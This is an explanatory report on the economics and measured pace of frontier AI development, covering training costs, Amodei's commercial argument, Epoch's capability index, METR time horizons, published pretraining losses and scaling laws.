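# Can frontier AI progress be sustained, and what will new frontier models cost to build?

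## What has to be true for frontier AI to keep improving and to pay

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies and individuals pay to use them for writing software, research and a growing range of office work. Their developers release successors every few months, and each generation has cost several times more to build than the last. Investors have funded this because they expect the models to keep improving and customers to pay enough for the improvement to cover the higher cost of the next generation.

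That expectation combines a technical claim, that models will keep improving, with a commercial one, that they will make money. A model can improve on schedule and still lose money, and a company can earn money for a while from a model that has stopped improving. Separating the two claims requires some knowledge of how a company builds a model and where in the process it spends money.

### From experiments to paying users

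The main input is compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The compute cost of a training run is the number of operations divided by the number one chip performs in an hour, multiplied by the chip's hourly price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, make this calculation for Nvidia's H800 chip, which can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. Real runs fall well short of that maximum, and Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches 15 to 35 percent of it. At 25 percent and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million.

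Spending begins well before the final training run, which produces the released model. Researchers first train many smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data, generate artificial training text, and check which ideas still help as the scale goes up. Some of the models from this stage are never released. Researchers often call the preparatory trials "derisking runs", as the research group Epoch AI notes in its breakdown of OpenAI's spending. People who quote the cost of training a frontier model often mean only the final run, although other work used most of the research compute at all three companies that Denain and Wu examined.

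Pretraining is the first part of the final run. A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. For each position in a huge body of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, what probability did the model assign to "chocolate"? Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token in the text, and average:

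L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and another 1/4 would score (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. This average is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

The model after pretraining is called the base model. It can continue almost any text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. Microsoft AI (2026), describing its MAI-Thinking-1 model, writes that the base model has wide knowledge and predictive skill, but that training has not yet settled how it should behave or work through a long problem. Microsoft uses "base model" for the model after mid-training, an added stage with more science, mathematics and code.

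Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Typically, developers first train it on good example answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly graded attempts more likely. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described pretraining as learning by imitation and reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how post-training has changed, from a three-step sequence in 2022 to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2025 and, in 2026, to training many specialist models and merging them into one.

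Researchers give different weight to pretraining and post-training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and that the many other methods mostly make use of it. Pachocki was explaining why OpenAI had decided to publish its loss figures. Raschka also treats pretraining as the foundation, but says that post-training makes the knowledge accessible and that the "harness", the software around the model, applies it. The balance affects cost because a company can repeat post-training on an existing base model without paying for pretraining again.

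After release, the company runs the model for its users, which engineers call inference. The weights no longer change. The company pays to train each model once, but every answer takes some compute, so inference costs rise with use. By then, researchers are already running experiments for the next model. In any given year, a company is therefore collecting revenue from one model while paying to develop another.

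### Getting better, leading and catching up

Arguments about the future of frontier AI often slide between three quantities.

The rate of improvement is the change in capability over time, such as points gained on a test per year. It does not measure what a company spends or earns. A company might get a better model by spending more, by finding a better method or by moving effort from one stage of training to another.

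The cost of reaching a new frontier is what a leading company spends to build a model better than any existing one, including what it spends on ideas that fail. The final training run is only part of this cost, and its cost can fall while the total rises. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, a weaker predecessor, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

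The cost of matching an old frontier can fall while the cost of leading rises, because the follower knows that level is possible and often knows roughly how the leader reached it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might close the gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models (loosely called distillation). Only inventing better methods offers a chance of overtaking the leaders. A company that copies must work out which details matter and then train a model for perhaps three months, while the leader moves on. Training on a rival's outputs probably saves a good deal of compute, but the follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

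The best-known confusion of these costs arose when the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, and stock markets reacted violently. But OpenAI had released the first reasoning model, o1, some months earlier, so DeepSeek's result was good evidence of what it costs to follow and much weaker evidence of what it costs to go first.

### Why "linear" depends on the scale

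People who call AI progress steady or linear have some scale in mind, and the choice of scale does a lot of the work. Suppose that an index of capability rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in spending:

index = 20 + 10 × log₁₀(spending in dollars)

| Generation | Index | Spending | Extra spending per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $100 million | – |
| 2 | 110 | $1 billion | $90 million |
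| 3 | 120 | $10 billion | $900 million |
| 4 | 130 | $100 billion | $9 billion |

The index rises in a straight line when plotted by generation, but the step from the third generation to the fourth costs a hundred times as much as the step from the first to the second.

The numbers in the table are invented, but real ones follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scores about 145, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores about 159. That fits the longer trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, where the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Over a longer period, training costs have multiplied by 3.5 each year. Dividing one trend by the other gives about 26 points for each tenfold rise in cost. Better methods and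 data also raised the scores, so this figure doesn't show how many points extra spending alone would buy.

Pretraining loss gives a different picture of the same years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures that OpenAI had published for its base models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The index and the loss measure different things, so both descriptions can be right. Neither shows how much customers would pay for an improvement. A ten-point gain on the index might be worth a lot to a drug company and nothing to someone who wants help with emails.

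### The commercial argument

The usual version of the argument comes from Amodei's Cheeky Pint interview, in which he used figures that he called a cartoon. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also trains a $1 billion model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on the next one. Its annual accounts show losses of $100 million, $800 million and $8 billion, even though each finished model has earned twice what it cost to train. Amodei left out the cost of inference, assuming that revenue would cover that too. On this view, a healthy company's losses grow while it invests in a much larger model each year.

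For the argument to work outside the cartoon, three things have to be true:

1. Models will keep improving at about the present rate.
2. Customers will pay for the improvement.
3. The revenue will arrive before rivals match the model.

If models stop improving, the money spent on the latest and most expensive one buys nothing. Amodei allowed for this and expected a one-time loss, after which the business would return to its earlier scale. Anthropic's prospects have since come to depend more on progress. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's filing for a share offering, reports that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Researchers measure past progress by benchmark scores and the length of task that models can complete. To forecast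 future progress, they rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute, and on projections of whether companies can obtain the chips, power and data.

Customers' willingness to pay is a separate matter from capability. Amodei claimed that if one model costs ten times more than another, it might perform like a clever doctoral student rather than a clever undergraduate, and that a pharmaceutical company will often value the better model about ten times as much. If costs grow as he assumed but revenue grows fivefold per generation instead of tenfold, the models earn $200 million, $1 billion and $5 billion. The first earns twice its cost, the second breaks even and the third recovers half its cost, even though capability improves exactly as before.

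Some customers already doubt that the best model is worth the extra price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said that some open models were as good. Companies' revenue and margins are better evidence than one executive's view.

The premise is harder to satisfy because a company has to commit to data centers one to two years before it knows what it will earn. Even with enormous demand, it can go bankrupt if it forecast more. Amodei said that if he bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion came in, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026).

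Critics have pressed hardest on competition between AI companies. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) compare frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates fast, because a company must extract a model's value before a competitor's model or its own next one makes it obsolete. Epoch AI expects any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a reply to Amodei's interview, describes companies as locked in, because one that stops releasing stronger models will see open models catch up at much lower prices. Sevilla and colleagues see ways companies could still profit: a market with few sellers can support high profits, companies can settle into different niches, and business contracts may keep customers from leaving at once. Company accounts, estimates of what followers spend and economic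 models of competition all bear on whether these protections outweigh the pressure from rivals.

These premises are also in tension. Fast progress gives customers a reason to buy the next model, which shortens the time the current one has to earn money. Slower progress would give a model longer to earn money only if rivals slowed down too. So evidence that models are improving quickly supports the first premise but may count against the third.

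### Paying several times and starting from nothing

Even if the commercial argument holds, the industry may be spending more than it has to. Amodei put the number of companies able to build frontier models at three to six. Each runs its own experiments and keeps many of the results secret. If four companies each spend $1 billion to find out that the same training method works, the industry spends $4 billion to learn one fact. In practice, rival teams also try different ideas, and buyers gain when sellers compete on price. Economists who study research races have tools for weighing the duplicated spending against these benefits, but they need to know how far the companies' experiments overlap, which outsiders can mostly only guess.

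A company that trains a new model from scratch may also be paying again for its own earlier work. It can instead use model reuse, which starts training from an earlier model's weights, or model growth, which first enlarges the earlier model, for example by adding layers. Distillation trains the new model on an older model's outputs without reusing its weights. Microsoft AI avoided distillation in pretraining. It used no text from language models and tried to remove such text from the data it collected.

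A model's name doesn't reliably indicate whether the company trained a new base model. According to Sevilla and colleagues, GPT-5.2 may have a different base model from GPT-5, despite its number, because its knowledge cutoff is later and its architecture is apparently new. A company that starts with fresh weights also still has its old code, cleaned data and experimental results. When Sevilla and colleagues tried to estimate GPT-5's development cost, they found no clear way to decide whether to include the research behind OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. Training experiments can measure how much compute reusing old weights saves, but outsiders depend on disclosures to know whether companies use the same methods at the frontier.

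## Measurements of how fast frontier models have improved

Three kinds of measurement go back far enough to show a rate of improvement: indices that combine many benchmarks, the time horizons published by METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), and the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026. All three show models improving faster now than in 2023, but they show the speedup at different dates, and researchers disagree about its cause.

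### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark works for the whole period. A test that separates the models of 2026 would have defeated every model of 2023, and today's models get nearly full marks on most tests from 2023. Epoch AI gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so that it can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a companion index made only of mathematics questions:

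P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model is right half the time. With a = 1, it is right 73 percent of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88 percent when its ability is two units above. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the recorded answers. Epoch AI then rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the scale of the main index.

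Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the frontier rose 20 points in a little under fourteen months.

Epoch AI got the present rate of 14 points a year by fitting a straight line to the scores of 13 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each held the record among reasoning models when it came out. They run from OpenAI's o1-mini, at 136.6 in September 2024, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 in June 2026. A separate line through ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. The division into reasoning and non-reasoning models is crude, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

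Individual scores are less certain than the slope of the trend line. Fable 5's 90 percent interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the 161.7 scored by the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro. In the data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, no model from the summer had beaten Fable 5, although the trend line had reached about 165 by then. The record had fallen further behind the line in November 2025, just before Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the gap in September 2026 may not mean that progress has slowed.

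### Testing which curve fits

A straight line will nearly always appear to fit 13 rising points well, so a harder test is whether another curve fits better. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI selected the 17 record-setting models from a set of 149 dating from December 2021 to December 2025, and compared a straight line with a line that bends once. Of the 5,000 bend dates it tried, 8 April 2024 fit best, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

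A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that fall with a closer fit and rise with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. It also scored better in about 90 percent of 2,000 random resamplings of the data on AIC, and about 80 percent on BIC. The date of the bend was much less certain, with a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't test a smooth curve, which might have fitted the data without a bend.

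Epoch AI's report of April 2026 filled that gap with eight candidates: a single straight line, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that steepen steadily, the most extreme of which goes to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI also used a stricter test. It fitted each candidate to only the early models, recorded the errors in its predictions for later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main score was the average error on models up to six months ahead.

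The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures Epoch AI tried (its main index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index). Reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper. But on each measure some of the steepening curves did about as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. It is therefore fair to describe the index as linear since September 2024, but the data are also consistent with a gentle upward curve.

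The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted these scores best, showing no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed an acceleration. Still, the three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and where developers have focused reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to grade, which includes much of what companies pay for, may not have sped up as much.

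### Time horizons

METR's measure has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a person. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take on average. Models then try the same tasks and succeed less often on the longer ones. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50 percent. The table shows time horizons that Epoch AI collected from METR beside scores from the capabilities index.

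| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) | Range for the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 5 | 2–10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 | 9–34 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 39 | 18–84 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 91 | 46–163 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 | 67–271 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 289 | 109–1,225 |

The horizon grows exponentially, so METR reports its doubling time. METR first estimated seven months, but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, though only six models supported that. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a later update, reports that newer models confirmed the faster pace, at about 3.5 months. The latest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is about 3.6 months, with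 the best public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, each year, compared with 3.3 for doubling every seven months.

The doubling time is known much more precisely than the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which ranges from under two hours to more than twenty. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it sometimes rests on a few attempts, or on an informed guess where no human succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.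 The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind that outsiders can't check. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and time horizons may have grown faster than METR reports.

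### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Benchmarks and time horizons measure finished models. Until November 2026, outsiders had almost no comparable measurements of base models, because developers guard their loss figures. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a possible basis for shared limits on the pace of development, though he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

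OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own codebase. A model can score well on public text by memorising it, but OpenAI's code is not public, so a low loss on it has to come from general skill at predicting code. The company had relied on this test for some time. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase "still the best thing" for the purpose.

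Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve and argued that loss alone is a poor basis for limits. The table's values come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, except the two oldest OpenAI figures, which are rounded and come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

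| Model | Date | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
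| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different text, so Claude's lower numbers don't mean that Claude predicts better. Within one company's series, a loss of L means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of e^(−L). That probability was about 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

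Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted the two slopes given earlier, 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year after. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. The second slope is about seven times the first, but other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

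The slower slope also averages two different periods. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell by 0.08 in about a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 over the next two years, up to o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. He sees renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

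Anthropic's loss has fallen more smoothly than OpenAI's. The listed values fall by about 0.017 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.03 a year between Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, although the models differ in size and the second period lasts only about three months. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

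### Why loss broke its trend and the indices did not

Epoch AI's capability index shows a straight trend line through February 2026, and METR's own capability index shows no break then either. If OpenAI's base models began improving several times faster that month, the indices might have been expected to bend upwards at about the same time.

Kaplan attributes the general mismatch between loss and index scores to reinforcement learning, whose effects loss does not capture. The table supports this. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but differ by more than 10 points. So for most of 2024 and 2025, nearly all the visible progress came from what developers did after pretraining.

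That could explain why an index rises while loss stays flat, but not why it keeps the same slope when loss starts to fall quickly. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an answer in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll, they suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, the long reasoning that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Improving that skill raises benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss, and how much each factor has contributed to OpenAI's models has varied over time.

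On this account, OpenAI's progress would have come mainly from better use of output in 2024 and 2025, and mainly from better base models in 2026, as gains from the first source shrank. This fits the dates, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis. If it is right, the index rose steadily partly by luck, because one source of improvement happened to pick up as the other slowed down.

### What caused the acceleration

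METR has the best access of anyone outside the companies. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust or rely on a chart of index scores.

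*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart several ways and found that what it shows depends a good deal on which models are included. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same pretrained model, so they add less independent evidence than they seem to. dprkay expected a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and the points matched this quite well. This does not contradict METR's argument against a jump on its own, but it leaves less of the acceleration to be explained by AI assistance.

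The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page with comments up to late 2026. nostalgebraist split the Epoch index by company and found that only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's did not accelerate until late 2025. Each company sped up once, roughly doubling its rate of improvement. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The simplest explanation may be that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, and that Anthropic began using it about a year after OpenAI.

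Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5. That agrees with both nostalgebraist and METR. OpenAI's rate up to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 depends on the starting point. It is about 16 points a year from GPT-5 and about 21 from GPT-5 Pro, which came two months later. A second speedup at OpenAI would be expected if AI assistance were now speeding up research everywhere, but the index has too few models to show whether one happened.

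Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, which fits awkwardly with nostalgebraist's account. The model scored 7.5 points higher than its predecessor, and then progress was slow for seven months. nostalgebraist could reply that the first use of reinforcement learning differs from its use on a large scale. That is plausible, but confirming it would require Anthropic's training records.

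Reinforcement learning doesn't affect loss, so the break in OpenAI's loss needs another explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, the company failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements they could not use in a large model. In about March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had far more computing power than its last successful base model had used, and could scale up several times in quick succession. gw does not claim to know this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

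The backlog explanation fits both the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and the weaker break at Anthropic, which had no comparable stall. A company can use up a backlog only once, so if this explanation is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. There was no sign of that by November 2026. The unreleased model's loss was 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, or about ten weeks' progress at the fast rate.

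The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. He also mentions that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict. For example, a model with an average loss of 0.91 on a file of 1,000 tokens has a total loss of 910. If the file is cut into 900 tokens instead, an equally good model has the same total loss but an average of 1.01. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its base models may have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the chart shows. The old slope would then be steeper than 0.022 and the break smaller. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so this can't explain why loss fell quickly in 2026.

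The choice of text also affects the measurement. OpenAI's sample is all code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the dull decisions that still bring gains. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else.

These explanations are compatible, because they mostly concern different data series, but they have different implications for future progress. Reinforcement learning and a cleared backlog each give a company a lasting but one-time gain, while help from AI could keep adding to the rate of improvement for as long as the AI systems providing it improve. The published data cannot yet distinguish between these two kinds of gain, and most of the evidence that might do so is in the part of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted.

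### What "linear" means on these scales

The straightness of Epoch AI's line depends on the formula behind it. Ability enters that formula as θ. One could equally well define strength as s = e^θ and difficulty as d = e^b, and write

P = s^a / (s^a + d^a)

The rewritten equation gives the same probability for every model and every question, but s rises exponentially when θ rises linearly. The two scales fit any benchmark result equally well, so benchmark results can't show which is the real scale of ability. IQ has the same problem, because nobody can say whether the step from 85 to 100 is as large an increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

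Even two indices of the same design can show different rates of improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's and 169.9 on Anthropic's, so the same two years of progress amount to 32 points on one and 40 on the other. Part of the gap is explained by Anthropic testing its own models in their best internal configuration. But Anthropic tests OpenAI's models as the public would use them, and the gain from GPT-4o to o3 is still larger on its index, at 22 points compared with 18 on Epoch AI's.

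Saturation is another problem at the top of the scale. With a = 1, a model five units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 99.3 percent of the time, and a model six units above it 99.8 percent. A few errors in the answer key would hide that difference. Because a test barely distinguishes between models that have mastered it, the newest models' scores depend on whichever hard tests researchers have added most recently.

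Progress that looks linear on one measure usually looks curved on another. While Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, METR's time horizon multiplied by ten. A chart of the horizon in plain hours would curve steeply upward, whereas the loss of OpenAI's base models was close to flat over most of the same period. The measures also rank models differently. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same score on Epoch AI's index, but METR's central estimate of the time horizon is twice as long for Claude, with overlapping ranges for the two models.

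Describing progress as "linear" is therefore less informative than it seems. The data do support the more modest claim that for about two years, each new record model has done things its predecessors could not, at intervals that have not lengthened. The time horizon comes closest to a unit with meaning outside AI, since people know what a day of skilled work costs. But it covers tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, and a model that fails at day-long tasks half the time cannot yet replace the person who does them.

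### Extending the lines to the end of 2029

Epoch AI itself extends its line only to 1 January 2027, when it reaches 170, with a 90 percent interval for the next record model from 166 to 176. Three more years at 14 points each would add about 42, or twice the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. At the older rate of 6 points a year the gain would be 18. The other measures diverge more:

| Measure | Latest value | End of 2029 at the recent rate | End of 2029 at the older rate |
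|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 27 hours | 27,600 hours | 950 hours |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.761 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the two time horizons equal about fourteen years and about six months of work. The gap between the recent and older rates for loss is just as important to OpenAI, which expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, the company would enter that range in about five months at the recent rate and in a little under three years at the older rate.

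Loss cannot keep falling at its recent rate. If the straight-line trend continued from GPT-6.2 Astra, loss would reach zero in less than five years, which would mean that a model predicted every token of unseen code with certainty. No model could do that, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to call a variable. The curve has to flatten somewhere above zero, and a straight-line fit can't show where.

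Extending Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 predicts a best score of about 144, well below the actual 162.5. The intervals around such a line show how far models scatter if the trend continues, but do not account for a new method changing the trend. Epoch AI tested its eight curves only on predictions of up to a year, and reasoning models have existed for little more than two years, so a forecast for 2029 has had no comparable test.

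The series also don't separate better methods from higher spending, since they all plot results against date. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead. If most of the improvement came from bigger budgets, it will slow once the budgets stop growing.

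## Scaling laws and why steady gains need growing inputs

A scaling law can show how much extra compute buys on its own, because it assumes that the methods stay the same. For pretraining, the usual form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the pretraining loss and C is training compute in FLOPs. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a company uses. The rest of the loss, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A depends on the methods and data, and the exponent α sets how quickly the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

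### What each further cut costs

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.05. Multiplying compute by k then multiplies the reducible loss by k^(−0.05). Cutting that loss by a tenth requires k = 0.9^(−20), or about 8.2 times the compute. Cutting it by the same absolute amount again, from 0.9 to 0.8 of its starting value, requires multiplying compute by a further (0.9/0.8)^20, or about 10.5.

| Reducible loss (start = 1) | Compute compared with the previous step | Compute compared with the start |
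|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | – | 1 |
| 0.9 | 8.2× | 8.2× |
| 0.8 | 10.5× | 87× |
| 0.7 | 14.4× | 1,250× |

Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20, or about a million times the original compute.

Researchers have found higher exponents than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093, measured on small language models, and cites 0.154 from a well-known 2022 study that used different data and a different tokenizer. The first cut takes about 3.1 times the compute at 0.093 and about twice the compute at 0.154. These multiples are much smaller than at the lower exponent, but each further cut still multiplies the compute needed. A company that relies on compute alone for steady gains therefore needs exponentially growing compute, and its spending must also grow exponentially unless chips become cheaper just as fast.

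### Getting more from the same compute

Better methods and data can do the work of a bigger budget. The simplest way to include them is a multiplier, M:

L = E + A × (M × C)^(−α)

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls M × C "effective compute", which is the common name for it. A method with M = 3 gives the same loss as tripling the compute. In the example above, an 8.2-fold efficiency gain would achieve the first cut in loss with no extra compute.

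Nobody knows precisely how fast M grows. A standard estimate, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, is about threefold a year for pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and found growth by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. An Epoch AI author guesses a factor of ten, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but says the guess might change from day to day.

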